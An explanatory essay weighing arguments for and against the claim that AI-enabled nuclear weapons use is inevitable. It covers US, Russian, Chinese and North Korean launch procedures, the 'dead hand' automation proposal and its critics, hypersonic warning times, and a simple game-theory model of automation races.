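# Is AI-Enabled Nuclear Weapons Use Inevitable? The Arguments For and Against

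## The claim and how nuclear launch decisions are made

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Each maintains sensors, communication links, procedures and trained crews so that its leaders can learn of an attack and order or withhold a nuclear strike. Specialists call this nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The American version is large and old. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of the US Congress, repeats an estimate that it includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The paper also gives an official forecast that sustaining and modernising them will cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034.

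That rebuilding coincides with rapid progress in AI, and much of the routine work inside NC3, such as sifting sensor data and comparing plans, looks like work AI could do. Officers, arms control specialists and AI researchers disagree about how large a role AI will have in NC3, and some people say AI-enabled use of nuclear weapons is inevitable. The dispute is hard to follow, partly because that claim can mean several different things.

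### Integration, delegation and use

Integration is the use of AI anywhere in the systems that inform, plan or carry out nuclear operations. Delegation means giving a machine the authority to start a nuclear launch without a further human decision. AI-enabled use is a nuclear detonation in war that AI helped cause, whether a machine or a person ordered it.

Suppose a state buys AI software that helps its radar operators tell missiles from debris. It has integrated AI, but it has delegated nothing, because its president still makes every launch decision. If it then builds a machine that is allowed to fire its missiles when an attack destroys the capital, it has delegated a launch decision. But if no attack comes in the next fifty years, the machine sits idle all that time and nobody uses a nuclear weapon.

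The claims also do not have to come true in order. AI could help cause a nuclear war even if no machine had any authority to launch. For example, AI radar software could mistake debris for an attack, the operators could believe it, and the president could order retaliation.

Experts hold different views on the different claims. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, expects AI to spread "inexorably" through national security and regards its arrival in systems adjacent to nuclear ones as "all but certain". But he thinks automated launch authority is a well-understood danger and relatively easy to prohibit. So when Wired reported in 2025 that nuclear experts consider the mixing of AI and nuclear weapons inevitable, readers still needed to know which kind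 of mixing the experts meant.

"Inevitable" also needs defining, because it can mean three things. In the strict sense, no choice by anyone could prevent the outcome. This is very hard to defend for equipment that governments must decide to buy, install and switch on. In the conditional sense, the outcome will follow if present policies continue. This is a forecast, and often a warning from someone who hopes the policies will change. In the cumulative sense, the outcome becomes nearly certain given enough time, because every year carries some chance of it. A person can believe this without expecting the event in any particular year or thinking that anyone intends it.

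### From warning to launch in the United States

Where AI could matter depends on how a launch decision is made. The United States is the usual example because it has released far more about its procedures than any other nuclear power (Wellerstein 2019, *NC3 Decision Making*). The most detailed public timeline is in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019). Bruce Blair was a launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the American intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in underground silos. His timeline assumes a Russian missile attack on the United States, and the minutes are approximate.

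| Minutes after Russian launch | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detection | Infrared satellites pick up the missiles' hot exhaust |
| 4 | Assessment | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat |
| 4–9 | Conference | Officers notify the president and dial in the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | Briefing | The head of Strategic Command sets out the threat and the options, and recommends one |
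| 10–15 | Confirmation | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | Decision | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | Authentication | The president names an option and proves their identity with a code |
| 18–20 | Transmission | The Pentagon war room sends the launch order |
| 20–27 | Execution | Crews check the codes, unlock the missiles and fire the ICBMs |
| 27–30 | Impact | The first Russian warheads detonate |
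| 35–40 | Execution | Submarines begin to launch |

Machines already detect missile launches, but people assess the warnings. Teams at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack, and at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, have about three minutes to state how confident they are in a warning. To guard against false alarms, the United States relies on "dual phenomenology", which the Congressional Research Service explains as two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. On Blair's timeline, the radars detect the missiles only between minutes 10 and 15. The briefing comes before then, so the president may start deliberating on satellite data alone.

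*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reported that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time for the conference. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone on the line with the head of STRATCOM. Their absence does not affect the president's legal authority to order a launch. The president has sole authority, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. A satchel known as the "football" holds the prepared war plans, and a card called the "biscuit" carries the codes that identify the president.

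Blair's timeline gives the president seven minutes to decide whether to launch. His 2018 article puts it at six or less in some high-threat situations, after a briefing that may last thirty seconds. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say less than ten. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, arrives at two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to confirm that an attack is real and to get the missiles out of their silos. The estimates probably differ because analysts set aside different amounts of time for those two tasks.

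All these figures also assume that a missile takes about thirty minutes to arrive from Russian territory. One launched from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in fifteen minutes, before the president would have finished deliberating under Blair's schedule. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles would probably escape detection.

After the president decides, the process is close to mechanical. The launch order is about half the length of a tweet and contains the war plan, the time to fire, the unlock codes and an authentication code that crews compare with one in their safe. If the codes match, the crews assume the order came from the president. As many as 400 ICBMs could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. Nobody can call them back, and Blair thought that if STRATCOM tried to stop the launch, it would almost certainly be too late.

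### Why the clock is so short

There is little time to decide because the United States keeps the option of launch on warning, which means retaliating after detecting an attack but before its warheads land. American officials tend to call this "launch under attack". Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) consider that label misleading, since the American missiles would leave before any attacking warhead had exploded (*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Stockholm International Peace Research Institute).

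The practice has had critics for decades. The National Security Archive (2019) recounts that the physicist Richard Garwin saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later an official under President Reagan, attacked it in the *Washington Post*. The Minuteman force kept the same alert status after the Cold War ended.

The alternative is to ride out the attack and respond later. This requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Silos are fixed targets, but submarines at sea are hard to find, and Blair wrote that the submarine force can wait months for direction. A president who trusts that force does not need to launch before the incoming warheads arrive. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack.

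Blair replied that practice differs from policy. Officers speak of "jamming" the president, or pressing for an immediate order to retaliate, and he reported that exercises still rehearsed this after President Obama had told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning. Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, said that the military had "powerfully biased" the president's choice in favour of firing before the first enemy warhead arrived. Defenders of the posture answer that the president can always wait, and that no president would read ambiguous data as an all-out attack in the present security environment. Both accounts can be right, because the rules permit delay even though the people who would have to delay have trained throughout their careers to act quickly.

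An AI system that saves three minutes is very useful to a leader who means to launch before impact, but of little use to one who is prepared to wait for days. Any argument for automation based on speed therefore depends on a policy of launch on warning, or on some doubt about whether the second-strike forces, or the leaders who command them, would survive.

### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise, a requirement specialists call always/never. The Pentagon's description of NC3 includes both enabling authorised use and preventing accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Prepared war plans and very short orders help meet the "always" requirement, while coded locks on the weapons, called permissive action links and introduced by the United States in the 1960s, help meet the "never" requirement.

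Improving one side often makes the other worse. Blair knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM, whose job at that point is to pass on launch orders quickly, retransmitted a practice order as a real one.

Someone must set the level of evidence at which warning software reports an attack, and that choice involves a trade-off between "always" and "never". Lowering the threshold means fewer missed attacks but more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. A better algorithm can reduce both kinds of error at once, which is a serious reason to want AI in early warning, but someone must still choose the threshold. Delegating the launch decision itself to a machine would greatly strengthen "always", since retaliation would no longer depend on the president being alive and reachable, but "never" would then depend on the machine's judgement.

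### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the human role in a weapon system. With a human in the loop, no weapon can fire until a person authorises it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself unless a person intervenes to stop it. With the human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene. For nuclear launch, the last two both amount to delegation, because the machine can start the launch without a further human decision.

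Phrases such as "human in the loop" don't specify which step they apply to. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) suggests that the human people have in mind is presumably someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged an apparent American missile launch to be a false alarm and did not report it as an attack. Petrov worked at the assessment step, where he decided what to report to his superiors. If a rule required a human only at the decision step, a state could replace someone in Petrov's role with software and still truthfully say that a human was in the loop.

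Since 2022, the United States has gone further, promising to keep a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions. Su and colleagues found that no state had fully spelled out which actions those are.

### How Russia and China differ

Wellerstein writes that in practically every nuclear state, one leader appears to hold the authority to order nuclear use. India is a partial exception on paper, because only a political council may authorise it. States differ more in the time available and their willingness to wait.

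Russia faces roughly the same missile flight times as the United States, and outside analysts describe its posture as launch on warning too. Its November 2024 nuclear doctrine lists receiving data on ballistic missile launches among the conditions that bear on nuclear use. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet "dead hand" system meant to ensure retaliation after an attack had killed or cut off the leadership.

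China has long declared that it will not use nuclear weapons first, which fits a plan to absorb an attack and then respond, but that plan may be changing. The US government cites China's new missile silos, among other advances, as evidence of a move towards launch on warning. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's rocket force, has said that the country can react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before enemy weapons land. Su and colleagues report that China is thought to be fielding a layered network of radars and satellites, which launch on warning would require.

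Neighbouring states have far less time than any of these. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the fighting with India in May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

### How far AI has entered nuclear systems

In March 2026 STRATCOM commander Richard Correll told a House subcommittee in his annual posture statement that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission". Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes this as one of several signs that the major powers are moving fast. Three months later, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisited an article they wrote in 2024 and reached a seemingly opposite view. They wrote that, for the Pentagon, putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking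 a back seat" to using AI in planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Their only nuclear example was AI in NC3 cybersecurity.

The two statements are compatible, because AI can be integral to the daily work of STRATCOM's staff and still rank low among the Pentagon's priorities. Correll was describing only that command, and the work he named was analysing and interpreting large streams of data, under a Pentagon programme to build an "AI-first" workforce. Scharre and Depp were ranking priorities across the whole department. None of them placed AI at the decision, authentication or execution steps.

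Other reports fill in the picture, mostly at the front end of the sequence:

- Early warning is semi-automated, and human operators still interpret what comes in, according to Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to weed out false missile tracks.
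- In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.
- GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, a report of August 2026 on remarks by Correll, lists decision support and wargaming among the uses of AI at the strategic level.
- Most of the current American modernisation replaces analogue equipment with digital, Dumbacher writes, without necessarily adding machine learning. She names nuclear planning, the integration of intelligence data and early warning as the likely exceptions.

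Some of the relevant AI is used before any missile is launched. *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (The New Republic, June 2026) looks at "left of launch" operations, in which a state tries to stop enemy missiles on the ground by cyberattack, sabotage or air strike. It reports that AI is increasingly part of the systems that predict when an adversary is about to fire. A mistaken prediction could start a crisis even though there is no missile in the air for a warning satellite to detect.

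By the definition above, the United States has already integrated AI to a modest extent, mainly in analysis and support. In September 2025 Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Whether that is still true of the United States depends on how strictly one reads "directly". There is no public evidence of delegation in any state, and the American, Chinese and Russian governments have all said that people will keep control.

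Much less is known about Russia and China. Su and colleagues found that AI had "not yet been directly associated" with any country's efforts to build a launch-on-warning posture, although numerous nuclear states have explored its use in early warning. Western studies of the Russian debate describe a broad consensus among Russian experts that people should remain at the centre of nuclear decisions, but expert opinion does not show what equipment Russia uses. In China, "NC3" refers mainly to the software and applications of command systems, while the American term also includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces.

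No country discloses the design of its warning software, the thresholds it uses or the form in which its output reaches a commander. The United States does publish budgets, testimony and contracts from which outsiders can infer something. Russia and China publish less, so a lack of public evidence of AI in their launch systems is weaker grounds for believing there is none than it would be for the United States.

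## The argument that competition will lead states to automate launch

People who expect states to automate launch usually attribute it to competition. They accept that almost every leader would rather keep the launch decision. But they argue that a leader who fears defeat, or fears being unable to retaliate, may give it up anyway, and that rivals will then feel they have to follow.

Four pressures could lead states to automate launch. Warning of an attack may become too short for a person to act on. Leaders may expect to die before they can order retaliation. A threat that nobody can call off may win concessions that an ordinary threat would not. Methods that armed forces adopt to fight at machine speed with conventional weapons may spread to nuclear weapons. These pressures are independent and affect different states.

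### Warning time and the dead hand proposal

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), two American deterrence specialists who had designed courses on NC3 for the Air Force, made the best-known argument from warning time in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They pointed out that Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States and that missiles cut this to half an hour or less. They expected new Russian and Chinese weapons to cut it again. Stealthy cruise missiles fly low and steer around radar. Hypersonic weapons fly through the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Some are gliders that coast to the target after a rocket accelerates them, and others are cruise missiles powered by an engine throughout the flight. They quoted an engineer at the research organisation RAND, who said that a hypersonic weapon might arrive six minutes after launch.

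Lowther and McGiffin called the trend "attack-time compression". At present the United States detects an attack, decides on a response and directs its forces to carry it out. They suggested moving the decision to the front:

1. Before any attack, the president decides how to respond to each of a range of possible attacks.
2. When sensors pick something up, an AI system judges whether it is an attack, and of what kind.
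3. The system selects the approved response that fits.
4. The system sends the order to the forces.

No person acts after the first step, so the proposal goes further than the Soviet Perimeter system, a last resort for when the leadership was dead or cut off. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) notes that the American version would not necessarily require a nuclear explosion before launching.

Lowther and McGiffin offered this as one of four options. The United States could instead build forces able to absorb a first strike, such as by putting ICBMs on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence showed an attack was imminent. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, so that they had as little time to respond as Americans did and would want to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the choice among the four was not their primary concern. They also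 conceded that AI cannot learn from repeated nuclear wars the way a program can learn from repeated games of Go, and that a six-minute limit would remain a fundamental problem even with AI to help.

Most of the response was hostile. *'Skynet' Revisited* (Klare, 2020) quotes Shanahan, who was then running the Pentagon's AI centre, as answering "No. We do not" when asked about the article's claim that America needed such a system. Shanahan wanted AI almost everywhere else in the department.

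Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had attacked a straw man. He wrote that the title of the article they criticized was meant to provoke, and that AI was only one of four options. He still thought it "easily conceivable" that the order would become decide, detect, direct, and that competition with Russia and China might force the United States to adopt technologies its leaders were confidently ruling out. This competitive argument does not require automation to be a good idea. He also objected that critics wanted AI to be perfect, although people under stress make mistakes too, and the world had avoided nuclear disaster through layers of checks rather than through flawless individuals.

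Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) set out the fullest version in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. They proposed that each new president work through a set of attack scenarios with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. The system would store the choices and run in one of two modes. In manual mode, it would process warning data faster and, during the emergency conference, show the president the option closest to the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming attack to a stored choice and authorise the response itself. A president in a crisis could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary so. As a safeguard, several algorithms of different design would assess the same data, and a person would step in if their assessments differed.

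Lowther and McGiffin maintain that this avoids giving AI decision-making authority, since the president has already decided. But the automatic mode does delegate that authority. Even if a president decides in advance how to respond to a type of attack, somebody or something must still judge whether a particular event is an attack of that type. Petrov made this kind of judgement in 1983. In the automatic mode, a machine would make it and then launch.

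Manual mode addresses a real weakness. Presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president facing an attack would be doing the job for the first time. Rehearsing the choices in peacetime would help with that, whether or not anyone built the automatic mode.

The agreement rule gives less protection than it seems to. It guards against a fault in one algorithm, but not against bad data that reaches all of them. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Field that developers would have to train warning algorithms entirely on simulated attacks, because no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another. If the algorithms disagree, the decision returns to a person who has even less time to make it.

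### The reply to the proposal

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) is the most detailed rebuttal, though it begins by agreeing with much of the case for integration. In 1962, American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographs of it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the two sets until January 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had ended. During the crisis, American commanders were planning to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing that they had this evidence of warheads there. O'Brien thinks software that connected such records quickly would make a crisis safer.

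He did not think the same reasoning extended to launching weapons, partly because he thought the new Russian weapons had changed little. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with intercontinental range, might destroy a port, but it cannot reach STRATCOM's inland headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could threaten Washington, but they could already do so during the Cold War. Vladimir Putin had said openly that the new weapons were meant to get past American missile defences, which is a different purpose from catching a president unprepared.

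O'Brien's other objection was that an automated launch system would lack the complete, reliable data that a Go program has about the board. In a crisis, the adversary has good reason to feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting starts it may destroy the sensors and the links that carry their reports. An automated system has to treat a sudden loss of data either as a sign of attack or as noise, so automation does not remove the conflict between "always" and "never". If the system reacts readily, it may launch by mistake. If its designers make it tolerate such losses, it is no longer clear that it solves the problem better than the people it replaced.

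He also listed cheaper ways to keep a president in command: mobile command posts, duplicate communications, and mid-air refuelling for the next Air Force One, which would let a president stay aloft for hours longer. A president could also give submarine captains sealed letters to open if the government had been destroyed. Each of these gives people more time to decide, though sealed letters do so by having the president make some of the decisions in advance.

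### Whether hypersonic weapons shorten warning

O'Brien claimed that a hypersonic glider is slower than a traditional ICBM over a long flight and would therefore give the president more time. Tracy and Wright (2021) tested this sort of claim with a computer model in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*. They used the dimensions of an experimental American glider and compared its flight with that of ballistic missiles carrying the same weight on the same booster rocket.

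The glider takes a short, low path, but drag slows it down. If it starts its glide at 6 kilometres per second, it loses half that speed over the next 6,000 kilometres. A ballistic missile avoids most of the drag by flying above the atmosphere. Its usual, most fuel-efficient path climbs more than 1,000 kilometres, which makes the journey longer. A flatter path, called a depressed trajectory, is shorter.

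Over intercontinental distances, the glider arrived somewhat sooner than a ballistic missile on the usual trajectory, but later than one on a depressed trajectory. O'Brien was therefore wrong about the usual trajectory. But this correction does little to support Lowther and McGiffin's argument, because a state that wants the fastest possible intercontinental strike can use an older weapon, the ballistic missile, on a depressed trajectory.

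Satellites can also detect gliders. They pick up the booster's exhaust, as they would for an ICBM, and air friction then heats the glider until it glows brightly in infrared. Tracy and Wright calculated that the older American warning satellites could track a typical glider for the first 19 minutes of its glide, and the newer ones almost to the end. Ground radar is less effective because the curve of the Earth hides a low-flying glider until it is within a few hundred kilometres.

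That last point matters more for the United States than one might expect from their overall conclusion that gliders are unlikely to reduce response time meaningfully. On Blair's timeline, radar confirms the satellite warning between minutes 10 and 15, but it could confirm a glider attack only in the last few minutes of flight. The total warning time would be about the same, but much less of it would remain after confirmation. Automating the launch would not help with this, because an automated system would have to wait for the same radar confirmation. A second type of sensor that could detect gliders earlier would help.

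*In support of US hypersonic system development* (Defense News, 2021) objected that Tracy and Wright had modelled only long-range gliders, one part of the American hypersonic programme. The objection is fair, and the six-minute figure comes from a different weapon, the hypersonic cruise missile. But a missile at five times the speed of sound covers only about 550 kilometres in six minutes. In that time, one launched from a ship or submarine off the coast could hit Washington but not the ICBM silos in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming.

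*Hypersonic Weapons* (2023), a follow-up by Tracy and Wright, supports O'Brien's view of what gliders are for. It identifies defeating missile defences as the main motive for building them, and finds that manoeuvring warheads on ballistic missiles would often perform better.

Submarine missiles with a flight time of about 15 minutes have existed since early in the missile age, and American presidents kept the launch decision throughout. Hypersonic cruise missiles could shorten the time to decide by several more minutes, mainly for leaders in capitals near the sea. That is a reason to worry about whether those leaders would survive, but a much weaker reason to think that the whole retaliatory force would be lost unless a machine fired it.

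### Leaders who expect to be killed

A state that fears decapitation, a strike meant to kill its leaders before they can give orders, has an obvious reason to automate launch. If retaliation will follow anyway, the enemy gains nothing by killing the leader. The Soviet Union built Perimeter with this in mind, and North Korea has since put the idea into law.

North Korea's 2022 nuclear law gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear use. It also provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" under a preset plan if an attack endangers his command and control. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets the clause as a response to the threat of a decapitation strike, which South Korea and the United States have simulated in joint exercises.

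The word "automatically" in the law could equally describe pre-delegation, in which a leader authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. *New North Korea law outlines nuclear arms use, including preemptive strikes*, a news report from the time, considered the possibility that Kim would hand launch authority to lower commanders in a crisis. The clause is good evidence that fear of decapitation pushes a state towards retaliation without a new order from its leader, but it does not show that North Korea has handed the launch decision to software.

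Still, a dictator has a particular reason to prefer software. Pre-delegation requires him to trust officers with nuclear weapons, and they might use them against his wishes or refuse to use them. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) suggests that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that only a few trusted people need to control them. North Korea seems to want both central control and certain retaliation, which are hard to combine in a plan that relies on people. *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) reports that the country's revised constitution sets out command-and-control procedures for an arsenal Han puts at roughly 60 to 100 weapons. According to *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026), the text that Pyongyang put online in November 2026 strengthens Kim's authority over the nuclear forces.

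The 2026 war in Iran gave leaders more reason to fear that a stronger enemy would try to kill them at the start of a war. Bennett (2026), in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, recounts that the United States struck about 1,000 targets on the first day and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties, with exceptional intelligence on where Iran's leaders were. Many senior figures died. However, the Iranian government survived, and Bennett thinks that American intelligence on North Korea's leaders will almost certainly never be as good. If someone with authority is likely to survive even a very well-informed attack, a line of succession and a protected radio may be enough to ensure retaliation without automating launch. Kim might not find this reassuring, though, because his successor would give the order only after Kim had died.

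### Threats that nobody can call off

The two previous pressures are defensive. The third could tempt a state that wants to take something.

A threat to use nuclear weapons against a state that can retaliate is hard to make credible, because both sides know that carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling described a way around this, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) retells his example of two climbers roped together on a mountain. One climber cannot credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But he can edge closer to the drop, where either of them might slip, and the other may give in before that happens. In nuclear brinkmanship, a state likewise deliberately raises a risk that both sides share and waits for the other to back down.

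The game of chicken illustrates the same point. Two drivers head towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, as long as the other driver can still steer.

Leaders can also bind themselves by staking their reputation on a public threat, putting forces on high alert or pre-delegating authority. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that all of these still leave the launch decision to a person, who may back out at the last moment. A machine programmed to fire when NATO troops enter Estonia would launch without that decision. That could make the threat more believable, and their survey experiments offer modest, uneven support for this.

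A state cannot easily prove what its automated launch system will do, however, because the automation consists of software. Horowitz and his co-authors observed in their 2019 paper that a government that automates without being able to show it is like a driver in a game of chicken who has torn out the steering wheel but cannot get it through the window. The driver can no longer swerve, and the other driver does not know it.

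Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a state would be very unlikely to show its source code to an enemy looking for weaknesses, and that if automated threats work, a state has a reason to pretend it has automated. They reply that spies may find out the truth, that a leader caught bluffing will lose credibility later, and that even a moderate chance that the system is real might make the target back down. But if a moderate chance is enough, a convincing lie gets most of the benefit without the danger, so brinkmanship gives states a stronger motive to claim they have automated launch than to do it.

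Lowther and McGiffin's design has another problem as a bargaining tool. A president who can switch the system to automatic can presumably switch it back, so an adversary who knows about the switch may conclude that the president can still back down.

### Machine speed from conventional war

Michael Klare, a scholar of peace and security studies, expects much the same drift toward automated launch as Lowther does, and is alarmed by it. In his account, armies automate conventional war, and automated nuclear launch follows without anyone having set out to create it.

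His earlier essay in The Nation, *Alexa, Send Nukes*, borrows the word "hyperwar" from John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur. They foresee battles in which people give broad instructions while machines make thousands of individual decisions. Whoever shoots first in such a battle tends to win, so each side hands more of the work to machines. James Mattis, then the defence secretary, expected people to keep a significant role in AI-enabled weapons for perhaps 10 or 15 years, but "not for 100". Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not let a machine decide to kill. He added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete.

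By 2020 Klare could point to a specific way for AI to enter nuclear systems. The Pentagon was building a network, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), to gather data from sensors across all the services and send it to combat units at machine speed. It planned to have AI recommend responses later on. General John Hyten, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a former head of STRATCOM, said that "JADC2 and NC3 are intertwined" and that each had to inform the other. Klare inferred that data from a conventional battle would flow into the nuclear system and could raise its estimate of the nuclear threat.

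New conventional missiles make this worse. Some can reach a radar or command post in as little as five minutes, and the defender may not know whether they carry nuclear warheads. If several states had automated systems watching one another, Klare feared a "flash war", like the sudden stock market crashes that trading algorithms can cause. One system could classify a movement as preparation for attack and order precautions. The other side's system could then classify those precautions the same way, and the exchange would escalate before anyone could stop it.

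Klare and Lowther disagree more about what to do than about whether competition will lead states to automate launch. Lowther wants the United States to automate launch before Russia and China do. Klare wants Congress to question each step toward automation and the three powers to discuss the danger, which implies that he thinks they could still stop.

This argument for integration is convincing, since shared data networks save money and commanders want them. But it doesn't show that states will delegate launch decisions, because a network can carry data into NC3 without having the authority to launch. Hyten himself said that some parts of NC3 would have to stay separate "because of the unique nature of the nuclear business". Horowitz specializes in how militaries adopt new technology. In a 2026 article, he and Schwartz call the integration of AI into military systems "inevitable", but judge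 that most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use.

They take an indirect version of the argument more seriously. If AI makes conventional war so fast that a state could lose in days, its leaders may fear for their own survival and their nuclear forces much sooner than in a slower war. Those leaders might then automate launch as insurance, or as a last gamble to reverse a defeat. Faster conventional war would encourage automation by intensifying the fear of decapitation and the temptation to bluff or bargain.

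### A game between two states

All four pressures are reasons for one state to automate. The claim that states in general will do so also requires that automating be each state's best choice if it expects its rival to automate, and perhaps even if it does not. A simple game shows when this is true.

Two rival states each choose whether to automate launch or to show restraint and leave the decision with people, without knowing what the other will choose. Each state gets points depending on the outcome, and more is better. In every version below, each state gets 4 points if both show restraint and 2 if both automate. The versions differ in how many points each state gets when one automates and the other shows restraint.

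| Version | Both restrain | Automate alone | Restrain alone | Both automate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | Automate, whatever the rival does |
| Trust | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Restrain if the rival is more than 50% likely to |
| Safe restraint | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Restrain, whatever the rival does |

In the race, a state gets 5 if it alone automates and 4 if both states show restraint. If its rival automates, it gets 2 by automating too and 1 by showing restraint. Automating is better in both cases, so game theorists call it dominant. Both states therefore automate and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 4 they could have had by showing restraint. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and people who call automation inevitable are usually assuming something like it.

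Now suppose that automating alone is worth only 3, because the risk of an accident outweighs whatever advantage it brings. A state that expects restraint should show restraint, since 4 beats 3. A state that expects automation should still automate, since 2 beats 1. Everything depends on expectations. Let *p* be the probability that the rival shows restraint. The average payoffs are:

- for restraint, 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
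- for automating, 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint is better when 1 + 3*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, or when *p* is greater than one half. If a state is 70% confident that its rival will show restraint, restraint is worth 3.1 and automating is worth 2.7. At 30% confidence, restraint is worth 1.9 and automating is worth 2.3, so two states that both wanted restraint could end up automating out of mistrust.

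In the last version, a state that restrains alone also gets 3. Restraint then gives a state 4 rather than 3 if its rival restrains, and 3 rather than 2 if its rival automates. The state can therefore choose restraint without trusting its rival or knowing what its rival has built.

### Which game are states in?

How much a state loses by holding back while a rival automates depends mainly on whether it could still retaliate after an attack. If its submarines or mobile missiles would survive, along with someone able to command them, the rival's automated system does little to weaken it. Responding to the dead hand proposal, Horowitz told Field that a country with a secure second strike can absorb changes in the speed of attack. Lowther and McGiffin answer that a second strike means a first strike has already landed. That is true, and it would be terrible, but launching faster would only save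 the missiles that the incoming warheads were about to destroy, without stopping the warheads themselves.

Small improvements in survivability also make restraint less risky. In the trust version, raising the payoff for restraining alone from 1 to 1.5 lowers the confidence a state needs that its rival will also show restraint from 50% to about 33%.

When only one state automates launch, it gains a lot if it would otherwise lose its forces, or if an automated threat would win it territory. It gains less as the risk of malfunction or hacking rises, and less still if its rival does not believe the system exists.

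If Klare is right about flash wars, 2 may be too high a value for the outcome where both states automate. If that outcome is worth 0 and the other numbers in the race stay the same, a state whose rival has automated does better by restraint, which is worth 1, although it would still prefer to be the only one to automate. The race then becomes chicken, the game used to model brinkmanship. Each state has a reason to rush to automate first, but it would not be rational for both to automate.

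The competitive argument tends to treat nuclear weapons like conventional ones, where a rival's faster machine makes one's own slower machine less effective. A jet that reacts late gets shot down. A rival's automation would not weaken nuclear retaliation in the same way. If Russia automated its launch system tomorrow, American submarines would be no easier to find and Russian missiles would fly no faster. The new danger to the United States would be a mistaken Russian launch. Automating American launch would not prevent that, and might make it more likely by giving the Russian system more sudden movements to misread. Washington would do better to avoid anything that looked like an attack and to keep a line of communication open to Moscow.

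An exception is a state that relies on launch on warning because its forces could not survive an attack. If it believes that a rival is automating as part of a plan to strike first, it has reason to speed up its own response. Horowitz and colleagues therefore expect the states least sure of their second-strike capability to be the most willing to take risks with automation. They cite research on China in which officials worried more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false one. That preference makes sense for a country that doubts its forces would survive.

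Rivals may face different incentives. North Korea might feel pressure to automate launch while the United States feels safe without doing so. North Korea would then automate, but the United States would not follow. Competition would lead to automation everywhere only if most nuclear states felt as insecure as the weakest of them.

An arms build-up can therefore also reduce the pressure to automate. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend stronger second-strike forces for this reason. They expect China's arsenal to grow from about 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035, and Lowther and McGiffin treat that growth as a reason for an American dead hand. But if the new Chinese missiles can survive an attack, China has less reason to build a dead hand of its own.

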